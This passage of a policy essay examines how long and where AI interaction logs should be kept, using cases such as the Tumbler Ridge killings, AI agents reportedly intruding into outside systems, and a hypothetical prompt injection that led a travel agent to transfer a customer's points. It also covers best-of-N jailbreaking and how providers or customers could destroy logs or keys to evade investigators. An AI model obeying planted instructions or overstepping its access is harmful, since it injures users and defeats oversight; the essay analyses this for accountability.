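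A log can therefore shorten the delay if someone checks it, as well as last longer than the delay. The case also gives lawmakers a reason to stop AI providers from selling the minimum retention period as an optional extra, since a small travel agency would probably not buy it.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents seven days after the attack ended, a much shorter delay than in the Australian Medicare case, where it was at least 85 days. But by then the first warning signs, from late May, were at least 50 days old. A 30-day rule would have preserved the records of the attack but allowed the records of those early signs to be deleted.

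### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led OpenAI to tell the police. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

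O'Leary gives the month of the ban but not the day, so the attack came between 225 and 254 days later. By the end of December 2025, more than a month before the attack, a six-month minimum would have allowed OpenAI to delete the messages that led to the ban. It could have done so in good faith, since it had reviewed the account and decided the matter was closed.

McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI tried to block the release of thousands of surviving messages between the attacker and ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered their release on 3 December, with limited redactions, such as advice on weapons. Families, survivors and the provincial government need the messages for lawsuits over what ChatGPT told the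 attacker and what OpenAI should have done. A six-month retention law would not have guaranteed that the messages still existed.

The conversations alone cannot answer the second question. According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. To test this claim, a court needs the reviewers' notes and, if anyone overruled them, the reasons. A retention law should therefore require companies to keep the record of a safety review for at least as long as the conversation that prompted it.

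The Canadian government's response also assumed that OpenAI kept records for a long time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister told OpenAI's chief executive that he wanted the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. A company that kept flagged messages for only six months could have re-examined only those from the second half of that year.

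### How long providers keep records now

OpenAI and Anthropic both use 30 days as the starting point for how long they keep data from business customers who connect their own software to a model. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and the results of automated safety checks, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists longer retention periods for material that its safety systems flag.

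| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days by default | Deleted within 30 days |
| Conversations saved for the customer's use | Generally until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Flagged prompts and outputs | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |
| Scores from safety classifiers | In the abuse monitoring logs, so up to 30 days by default | Up to 7 years |

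Almost all of these periods are maximums. A policy of keeping flagged conversations for "up to two years" does not oblige Anthropic to keep one for even two months, so an investigator cannot count on a record existing.

Saved conversations may last much longer than 30 days, but they are kept for the customer to return to, and the customer can delete them. That is reasonable for someone removing an embarrassing chat, but it also lets a fraudster, or a company that expects a lawsuit, erase evidence. A legal minimum retention period would have to apply to a copy that the customer cannot delete early.

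Anthropic's retention periods also allow a classifier's score to outlast the conversation it rates. Suppose a classifier gives a conversation a high score for violent threats. The company deletes the conversation two years later but may keep the score for another five. An investigator in the fourth year could learn that the classifier had flagged the conversation, but not whether the user was planning an attack or writing a crime novel. The score is still useful for counting flags over time or checking whether the company ignored a series of them.

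The longer retention periods for flagged content would probably not have helped in the stolen-points case. The customer had asked to move a flight, and nothing in her request looked like abuse. If the classifier had detected the planted instruction, the agent might not have followed it.

### Whether cost or privacy is the tighter limit

Suppose a very large service handles one billion chats a day, and each takes up 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 English words. The logs would take up 4 terabytes a day, or 720 terabytes over 180 days. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $14,400 a month. Keeping them for a year would add about the same amount again, which is trivial for a company of that size.

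Agents produce far larger records. One agent run at 10 megabytes, the upper figure from the security exercises described earlier, takes up as much space as 2,500 of these chats. If the service also handled 100 million such runs a day, it would collect 180,000 terabytes in 180 days and pay about $3.6 million a month to store them. This estimate is deliberately high for text, although screenshots could push it higher.

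But those runs would also be expensive. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a run of that size costs about $2.50, while keeping its record for six months costs about a tenth of a cent, so a provider that can afford the run can also afford to store its log.

Retrieving records may cost more than storing them. A 2008 study cited by the European Commission estimated that, after the first year, an internet provider with half a million customers would pay €9,870 a month to operate its storage system and €28,960 a month to operate its retrieval system. The prices are out of date, and the records were short metadata, but the ratio suggests that an estimate based on disk space alone would leave out most of the cost, especially for small firms.

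Privacy is a much tighter limit. At one billion chats a day, a 30-day archive holds 30 billion conversations and a 180-day archive holds 180 billion. Hardly any of them will matter to an investigation, but they include people's illnesses, debts and arguments with their spouses. A thief or a government with a broad enough warrant would get six times as many conversations from the longer archive. Cheaper disks will not reduce this exposure. Lawmakers should therefore decide how long to keep content by weighing the exposure against the extra investigations that longer retention would make possible.

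### What a preservation hold cannot recover

A lawmaker could rely on preservation holds instead of a long retention period, or combine the two. The EU directive combined them by requiring companies to destroy data at the end of the retention period unless the authorities had accessed and preserved it. Bulgaria let the authorities have such data kept for six more months.

A hold can preserve only records that still exist. In a statement on 21 February 2026, 11 days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, the Government of British Columbia (2026) confirmed that police were pursuing orders to preserve evidence held by digital services companies, including AI companies. If an order had taken effect that day and only a fixed retention period had protected the logs until then, the oldest surviving message would have been from 22 January 2026 under a 30-day period, or 25 August 2025 under a 180-day period.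 Either way, the messages that led to the ban in June would already have been deleted. This was also a fast response to a highly visible crime, whereas a customer who doesn't check her points balance won't alert anyone to a problem.

A hold also has to specify what to preserve. If the police had asked only for the account that OpenAI banned, the order would not have covered the second account, which OpenAI did not find until the attacker's name was public. In the stolen-points case, a hold on one customer's session would save the evidence of her loss but not the sessions of other customers whose agents had read the same web page, because nobody would know yet who they were. Investigators also need some sessions in which the agent read the planted line and ignored it, to work out why it sometimes obeyed. An investigator could ask for a hold on every session, but that would amount to general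 retention.

A hold also cannot recover a record that the provider never made. Under zero data retention, there may be no content to preserve. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag. However, the change applies only to later use, and OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer with something to hide could stop or move to another service.

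A hold is a good way to extend a retention period, but the default period still has to be long enough for someone to notice the harm, work out that an AI system was involved, and find the right company to contact.

### One period or several

Compliance with a single fixed retention period is easy to check, but a period that suits the records of an agent with access to a bank account is hard to justify for a request for a soup recipe.

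The law could instead set longer periods for riskier uses. It could rely on the provider to flag dangerous conversations, as Anthropic's retention periods do. This keeps the archive small, but it misses incidents that look ordinary at the time, and some innocent users' conversations will be kept for years because a classifier flagged them wrongly. It also gives a provider that fears lawsuits a reason to flag less. It would be better to base the period on what the system can do. For example, the provider knows in advance whether an agent is set up to make payments, and an inspector can check that setting afterwards.

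Another option is to keep metadata longer than content. In the EU figures, keeping data for a year would have covered 93% of requests for internet data, and those requests were for metadata. After the content is deleted, investigators could still use the metadata to warn other victims or find a copy of the conversation elsewhere. But metadata can also be sensitive, since a record that someone used a crisis-support chatbot at three in the morning reveals a good deal about them even without the conversation.

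None of this solves the problem of conduct spread over many months, because L has no natural limit. For agents with memory, however, the provider could keep the text that led to a memory note for as long as the note is in use, plus six months. In the invoice example, this would preserve the first false note, which was 200 days old, without requiring the provider to keep everything else that long.

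A combined scheme might look like this:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Event records and other metadata | 12 months |
| Content of ordinary chats | 90 days |
| Content from companion chatbots, and from agents that can spend money, send messages or change other people's systems | 6 months |
| Text that led to a note in an agent's memory | While the note is in use, plus 6 months |
| Flagged conversations, closed accounts and the notes of safety reviewers | 2 years |
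| Anything under a preservation hold | Until the investigation or lawsuit ends |

The numbers are judgements, because there is too little evidence on delays to derive them. The scheme would have saved the records in both versions of the stolen-points case, and the messages behind the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case. But if nobody had flagged the attacker's second account, a hold on 21 February would have saved only its messages since 23 November.

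Each minimum also needs a maximum, or a provider could keep everything indefinitely and still comply. For records that the user has not chosen to save, the maximum could be about a month longer than the minimum, which leaves time for routine deletion.

A better estimate of how long to keep logs would require better data on requests for them. The EU directive required governments to report each year how old the requested data was and how many requests companies could not meet. Nineteen countries sent some statistics, but only nine broke them down by type of data and age. An AI law could require providers to report these figures, since they receive the requests. The failed requests would be the most informative, because statistics on successful requests omit incidents whose records were already gone.

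## Where the logs are stored and who holds the keys

Suppose the travel agency in the stolen-points case is in Japan. It stores its interaction logs in an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt and encrypts them with a key only the agency has. German police could seize the disks but not read them. An American court could order the cloud company to hand over its copy, but that would be unreadable too. A Japanese court could order the agency to produce the logs in readable form, even though they are stored on another continent.

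Which country the data is stored in, which organisation holds it and who can decrypt it are separate choices. Data localisation determines only the country, which matters least in this example.

### The case for and against local storage

Requiring companies to store logs locally gives domestic investigators someone within reach whom they can order to produce them. If a company refuses to hand over logs in a local data centre, police with a warrant can enter the building. If the logs are abroad and the company has no local office, investigators may have to ask another government for help, which can take most of a year. A foreign provider with local servers also risks losing them if it refuses to comply. India's requirement that companies keep their logs inside the country fits this reasoning, because CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, wants them soon after an incident.

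Local storage also makes it easier for a government to read its critics' conversations. A state that can send officers to a data centre has less need to persuade a foreign judge, who was sometimes the only real check on its access. Prompts and outputs reveal far more than login times, so storing interaction logs locally is riskier than storing network logs locally.

Localisation laws can also increase the number of archives. Some require only that a copy stay in the country, so a provider with users in 20 countries might keep 20 local archives and a central one. The extra storage costs little, but each archive has to be secured separately, and a thief can target the least secure. Other laws restrict exports, as China's Article 39 does for critical infrastructure. Such restrictions can avoid duplicates but leave the record of a single incident split between countries.

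AI companies already sell a voluntary form of localisation. OpenAI lets eligible business customers choose among ten regions for storing their content, and charges 10% more for recent models that qualify. In seven of the ten, including Japan and India, it promises only to store the content there and may process it elsewhere. The promise does not cover metadata, which is the part most like China's network logs, so those records may be stored in another country.

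Outside the United States, customers generally need OpenAI's approval for special retention controls before they can store data regionally. Most of these controls keep customers' content out of OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, so customers who choose local storage may end up with a less complete record. A law that required companies to store their logs locally, but not to create them, might leave investigators with almost no records.

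### One agent run in three countries

Suppose that in the Japanese version of the stolen-points case, the agency's software runs in Japan, the model runs in the United States, and the agent's browser runs on a rented server in Germany. Each company keeps only the records its own machines produce.

| Country | What the servers there hold | What those records suggest on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The agency's instructions, the customer's request and the final message | The agent moved the flight as the customer asked |
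| United States | The model version, the filter decisions and the reasoning trace | The agent misunderstood the airline's rules |
| Germany | The text of the web pages and the browser's clicks | A page contained an order to transfer points, and the browser later submitted a transfer |

The customer complains on 12 May. A Japanese investigator could have the local records within days, but they would mislead her about the cause. She needs both the German and American records to establish that the agent read and obeyed the planted instruction, so she has to make two requests abroad.

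This split is not technically necessary. The model had to receive the page's text to act on it, so the provider could have kept the whole session in one place and sent a copy to Japan. The record stays split if each company saves only its own part, or if each country bars records made on its territory from leaving. A law meant for incident investigation should require the company that runs the agent to be able to produce a whole session, wherever its parts came from.

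### Mutual legal assistance and the CLOUD Act

Mutual legal assistance is the traditional way to get evidence from abroad. The investigator's government sends a request to the other country's government, which decides whether to act on it. In the United States, the Department of Justice reviews the request and takes it to a court. For the content of private messages, the court normally has to find probable cause that the content is evidence of a crime. The company then gives the records to American officials, who forward them. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

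At that pace, a Japanese request made on 12 May 2026 would produce records in March 2027. A six-month minimum would let the provider delete them in early September 2026, so the investigator would receive nothing unless somebody stopped the deletion, even though the request was made in time.

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Japan, Germany and the United States have joined, deals with this problem. One member can ask another to quickly freeze specified data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares its formal request. The data then stays frozen until the other country decides on that request. The investigator still has to know which companies to name, and in this case she might not learn about the German server until she had seen the American records.

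In 2013 American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft challenged the warrant and won on appeal in 2016, but Congress changed the law with the CLOUD Act of 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court. Communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Storing an American company's records in Tokyo or Frankfurt therefore doesn't keep them out of reach of American courts.

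The Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders straight to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, which can spare their police the long wait for mutual legal assistance. The orders must concern serious crime, and a judge or other independent authority must be able to review them. They may not target Americans, who under the Act include companies incorporated in the United States.

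Under this last limit, Australian police could use the agreement to get a fraudster's chats from an American provider, but apparently not to investigate the provider itself. In the dispute over the Medicare portal, the suspected intruder was OpenAI's agent, so an investigator who wanted the agent's logs would probably have had to use the slower route or rely on OpenAI's cooperation.

Both routes exist mainly for criminal cases, so a safety agency that suspected a malfunction rather than a crime might be unable to use either. The CLOUD Act also doesn't require a company to be able to decrypt what it stores, so a cloud company could respond to an order with files it cannot read.

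The EU chose another approach in a 2023 regulation on electronic evidence, which applies from August 2026. It lets a prosecutor in one member state order a provider's representative in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the provider stores it. The regulation covers only criminal matters, but a log law could apply the same principle by requiring any provider that offers a service in a country to name a representative there and produce records by a deadline. Investigators would get most of the speed expected from localisation, and the law wouldn't dictate where the servers are.

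### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

In 2026, who holds the logs and who has the keys became a commercial dispute. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less widely available Claude Mythos 5. Customers could use them only if they let prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to any model the company designates as a substantial step up in capability and risk. The rule also covers access through other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

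Anthropic's reason for keeping the data was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the series. This argument supports keeping data for some period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that Anthropic did not argue that detection requires 30 days specifically.

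Many customers objected more to Anthropic holding their data than to the monitoring. According to Help Net Security, a regulated company that let Anthropic hold its data would have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some are also bound by laws on who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

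In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It still called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that also looks for patterns across requests but does not let OpenAI's staff read the content. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that some recent models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with customers' security obligations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*,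 early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

A day later Reuters reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the required data in their own clouds. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that this was not a return to zero retention, since a mandatory copy would still exist. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a security group for large American banks. They had asked, among other things, "who holds the data, who holds the keys" and when a human may look at the data.

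Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not ready, so Anthropic temporarily offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For those customers, it gave up the retention window it had called essential, but it continued to check individual requests.

If a bank accepted the June rule, took the exemption in September and moved to the new system in December, an investigator would need a session's date to know where to look for its records. Anthropic would have stored a July session for 30 days. It would have stored no content from an October session unless another exception applied, and a December session would be in the bank's own cloud. A statutory minimum would at least make the required retention period the same for all three sessions.

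### Where the systems stand now

The 30-day rule remains Anthropic's default for its Covered Models, which have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November. The temporary exemption, meant for eligible customers' internal business applications, covers the Fable models but not the Mythos ones. Anthropic may change or withdraw it.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached customers in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the release as a public beta. The safeguards work through Anthropic's platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, and support for Microsoft's cloud is planned.

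OpenAI now lists two versions of its system in its developer documentation. In the first, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, customers must set up storage they control. In the second, Private Retention, the content stays in encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages. OpenAI also has the right to keep flagged content from some zero-retention customers, which it calls Safety Retention, and its staff may read that content. None of this changes the settings for ordinary ChatGPT users.

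### How each design handles a conversation

In all these designs, software must read the actual prompts and responses to look for patterns in them. The designs differ in where the text is stored, who else can read it and who learns about a problem.

| Design | Who stores the content | Who controls the keys | Who receives an alert | Who could give the content to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
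| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or a cloud company | The company that stores it, unless an eligible customer adds its own keys | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers may read flagged content | The company that stores it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
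| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer, and perhaps OpenAI where the law requires it |

Suppose the travel agency uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all its options switched on. The agent's prompts and outputs go into the agency's cloud account, encrypted under the agency's key, and Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. Software then examines a rolling window of the agency's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials. If it finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no prompts or responses, so the agency's staff must look up the sessions in their own store.

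A customer can use its own keys without its own storage, or the reverse, so an investigator can't tell from the product's name where the records are. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. An investigator might therefore have to ask Amazon, rather than Anthropic, whether the monitoring had worked.

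Under OpenAI's design, the provider receives slightly more information. It gets a label for the type of activity and a severity level, which it can use to decide whether to restrict an account. A customer who wants to appeal can share the underlying content. The one exception to the secrecy is that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them, because US law requires it to report them.

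*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that both companies promise that their staff cannot read the data, which is weaker than promising that their systems cannot, since software they wrote must unlock the data to scan it. In early September neither company had explained how this worked or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper. But its documentation excludes privately retained content from human review "unless required by applicable law", which is hard to reconcile with the August preview, where staff have no keys and cannot read the content at all. The exception may cover only the child-abuse images. If it is wider, a court might be able to get the content from OpenAI without the customer's help.

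Another limit matters more for accidents. OpenAI says that, for at least some services, Private Retention keeps flagged content and a sample of requests. No filter had flagged the record of the stolen points, so it would be kept only if it was in the sample.

Separate stores may also hide patterns. Suppose the planted web page tricked one agent at each of 40 travel agencies. If the software examines each agency's store on its own, it would find only one odd transfer in each. Someone would have to compare the results across agencies to notice that all the points went to the same account.

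### When the holder is under suspicion

A log retention law has to work when the holder of the logs has something to hide, since investigators can usually get records from a company that wants to help. The holder could be the provider, the customer, an independent custodian or the state.

The provider has the fullest record, including the complete reasoning trace, its own filter logs and the sessions of other customers who encountered the same planted page. But it is also an obvious suspect. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR's researchers had to make return visits because OpenAI's first set of records was incomplete, even though OpenAI had invited them in. A less cooperative provider could leave out a filter log that nobody outside the company knew existed.

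Courts have some power over such a provider. In 2025 a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. But OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. The court also has to trust the provider's account of which records exist.

Outside inspectors can test that account. In November 2026 OpenAI announced the first phase of a scheme in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure workspace, discussions with employees and settling disputes. Inspectors who already know a company's systems would be much harder to mislead after an incident. But these inspectors are there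 by agreement, and a law could not rely on a company under investigation to keep inviting them.

An advantage of the new designs is that the provider cannot quietly remove the evidence of its own mistake if the customer holds the logs. The agency could give an investigator the planted text and the agent's tool calls even if the provider refused to cooperate. But the agency could not supply the provider's internal filter logs, or a full reasoning trace if the provider had sent it only a summary.

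The arrangement works badly when the customer is the suspect. For example, the agency may have instructed the agent to spend points freely and want to hide that. Because it controls the storage and the keys, it could destroy the key, which would have the same effect as deleting the whole archive and take less time. In Anthropic's design the alert also goes to the customer, so a dishonest customer would be the first to know it had been detected. With OpenAI's category label, someone else at least learns that something happened. Anthropic has a partial substitute, because it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its zero-retention agreements.

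Large banks have strong reasons to preserve records and regulators who watch them, but a small agency may have neither. Leaving the logs with customers also slows wide searches, since an investigator looking for other victims would have to approach each customer separately. A law could ease this by letting the investigator order the provider to search every log store for the planted line with its monitoring software and report only a count for each.

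A custodian independent of both the provider and the customer could hold a copy of the logs that neither of them can delete. None of the 2026 designs includes such a custodian. The custodian would not need to be able to read the logs, because a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split the encryption key into shares.

To divide a key among three parties so that any two can rebuild it, treat the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is

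y = 7 + 3x

The provider gets the point (1, 10), the customer gets (2, 13) and the custodian gets (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from that point to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

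A court can order the custodian to combine its share with the customer's if the provider is under suspicion, or with the provider's if the customer is. Neither the provider nor the customer can destroy the key alone. But the provider and the custodian could also open a bank's conversations without the bank's consent, which is what the banks wanted to prevent. The scheme suits an archive better than live monitoring, because monitoring software needs to decrypt data constantly.

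A custodian can preserve only the logs it receives. If the provider withholds a session that reflects badly on it, the archive will be incomplete, however secure it is. The custodian would also be an attractive target for theft, but splitting the decryption key into shares helps here too. A thief who stole everything the custodian had would get only encrypted files and one key share, which is useless on its own.

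If the state held the logs, investigators wouldn't depend on a reluctant company to hand them over, but the state can be a party to the dispute. In the Medicare case, the Australian government was both the victim and the accuser. If it had also held the only copy of the agent's logs, outsiders would have had no more reason to trust its account than OpenAI's. The state may also be the customer, for example when the police use an AI system to choose whom to investigate. And if the state kept an archive of everyone's conversations, it could read them without asking anyone for access. Even China's Article 23 leaves the logs with the operators.

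| Holder | If the provider is the suspect | If the customer is the suspect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | It can withhold or delete records | Good access | Outsiders cannot easily tell what is missing |
| Customer | Good access to prompts and outputs | It can delete the logs or the key | No internal provider records, and slow searches across customers |
| Independent custodian | Good access to whatever it received | Good access to whatever it received | It depends on the provider to send everything |
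| State | Good access at home | Good access, unless the state is the customer | Nobody independent when the state is involved |

No single holder passes the test in every case, so the law should put the evidence in more than one place. The provider would keep the complete session, because nobody else has all of it. For agents that can spend money or change other people's systems, the customer or a custodian would hold a second copy that the provider cannot alter. If a bank insists that its content stay in its own cloud, the provider could keep the filter logs, version numbers and other internal records. The bank would then accept a lock that stops it from deleting the logs or the key before the minimum period ends. Large cloud companies already sell storage with such locks, so the bank would lose some freedom but spend little money.

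## Who may read the logs and what privacy law allows

Each extra copy of an interaction log creates another opportunity for someone to read it. Most of the law on reading stored records developed around telephone calls, whose records contain fairly little information. A call record might show that a woman phoned a cancer clinic at 9:10 and spoke for 12 minutes. Her chatbot log might contain her diagnosis, the name of a sister who could carry the same gene, and a question about whether she has to tell her employer.

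Legal problems and trade secrets end up in the logs in the same way. A tenant who wants to sue her landlord may describe the weak points of her case, and an engineer may paste in his company's source code to find a bug. Agents collect even more. If an agent sorts a user's email, it copies messages from everyone who wrote to her into its log without their knowledge.

Call records can be revealing too. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), said in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022) that a large set of such records can expose a person's habits, movements and friendships, which is information "no less sensitive" than the content of the calls. But someone has to infer these details from many records, whereas a user may state them outright in a single chat.

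### Whether people hold back when they expect a record

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which annulled the EU's data retention directive, the CJEU reasoned that people are likely to feel under constant surveillance if companies keep their data and others use it without telling them. The court offered no measurements, but the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published some from another setting in 2016. He found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013, and that the longer-term trend changed as well. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about her own drinking has more to lose than someone looking up a subject in an encyclopaedia.

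*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) describes a study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Overall crime fell, but only at least a year after a country began to require data retention. It seemed to fall because people felt watched, since the study did not trace the drop to more arrests and prosecutions.

Deterrence is no benefit when AI logs are kept to explain accidents, because a software fault can't be deterred. The feeling of being watched could still stop people from asking harmless but embarrassing questions. It is hard to guess how strong this effect would be, since AI companies already keep chats and few users know for how long. People probably care more about who can read their chats than about whether the chats are kept for 30 days or 180.

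### Five rulings on blanket retention

The EU rulings concern traffic data (such as who called whom and when) and location data (such as which mobile phone mast a call used). *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) traces how the court's position developed.

| Ruling | What the court struck down or ruled out | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Rights Ireland, 2014 | The EU directive that made companies keep everyone's phone and internet metadata for 6 to 24 months | No particular scheme, though it accepted fighting serious crime as a legitimate aim |
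| Tele2 Sverige and Watson, 2016 | National laws that required the same kind of blanket retention to fight crime | Targeted retention for serious crime, with a court or independent body reviewing access |
| La Quadrature du Net, 2020 | Blanket retention of traffic and location data to fight crime | Temporary blanket retention against a real threat to national security; retention of everyone's internet addresses for serious crime; quick freezes |
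| SpaceNet, 2022 | A German law with much shorter periods and strict access rules | The same exceptions as in 2020, including retention targeted at particular places |
| La Quadrature du Net, 2024 | Retention of internet addresses for ordinary offences if others could combine them with revealing data | Retention of those addresses even for copyright offences, if companies keep the different kinds of data strictly apart |

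The CJEU struck down the 2006 directive for several reasons. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It set no objective test for who could read the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. Its six-month minimum also applied to every category of data, regardless of its usefulness.

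Germany tried to meet these objections. Its law required companies to keep most of the data for ten weeks and location data for four. Authorities could read it only for particularly serious crimes or specific dangers, such as a threat to someone's life. The court rejected the law despite these limits. eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law* notes that the law had been on hold since 2017. The court reasoned that keeping data and reading it are separate intrusions that each need their own justification, so limits on reading the data can't make up for keeping too much of it.

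The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, requires safeguards for retained communications data equivalent to those for secret surveillance. But in a 2024 case from Slovenia, it had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be considerably important to law enforcement, though it acknowledged that nobody had shown this with empirical data.

### The stalled EU proposal

The European Commission has been considering a new retention law. An expert group it set up in 2023 wanted rules for present and future "data handlers", including any service provider that could give access to electronic evidence. Read broadly, that includes AI companies, although the group was concerned with metadata. Europe's data protection authorities warned that such a wide retention duty could amount to mass surveillance.

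The Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. In July, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported that the Commission had not published the results and that at least one influential country had reservations. Most member states want companies to keep metadata for about a year, and no less than six months. Germany has its own, smaller plan, under which internet addresses and some port numbers would be kept for three months. The port numbers help distinguish users who share an address.

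A Belgian case before the CJEU may change what the law allows. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court's judges, argued that countries could require blanket retention of traffic and location data to combat fraud and attacks on networks. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), this would require a "genuinely watertight separation" between categories of data, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's life. His opinion does not bind the court, which will rule later.

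Szpunar still considered the Belgian law unlawful, partly because it sometimes let companies decide which data they needed to keep and extend the retention period themselves. China's rule seems to share part of this fault, since it does not define "relevant network logs."

### Whether EU law would bar six months of AI content

None of these rulings was about AI. From 2016 onwards the court was mostly interpreting a directive on communications services, and a company whose chatbot answers its own users probably does not provide such a service. But Digital Rights Ireland rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU lawmakers whatever industry they regulate, and national lawmakers when they act within the scope of EU law. A national duty to keep AI logs would almost certainly fall within that scope, because the logs contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection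 Regulation (GDPR) governs.

Under the GDPR, a company should collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. It should keep only the data that purpose needs, and only for as long as needed. In the stolen-points case, the provider could limit the data it keeps by recording that the customer supplied a password, but not the password itself. A law can require a company to keep more data than it would choose to, but the law has to be proportionate.

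A duty to keep content is harder to justify than a duty to keep metadata. Under the Charter, no public aim can justify a law that violates the essence of a right. In 2014 the court found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications. That reasoning would not cover a duty to keep prompts, which are content. In 2015, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court held that a law giving authorities general access to content violates the essence of privacy. A law that made companies keep content but let officials read only individual sessions, with approval for each one, might therefore pass this part of the test.

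A retention duty would still have to be proportionate, and the case for one covering every chat looks very weak. The German law required only metadata to be kept, for ten weeks at most, and still failed that test. Keeping everyone's prompts for six months would reveal more, and for longer. The court also accepts an intrusion this serious only for aims as important as fighting serious crime, and many AI incidents, such as a faulty filter or a theft of 40,000 points, are not serious crimes.

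A lawmaker could try four ways round this:

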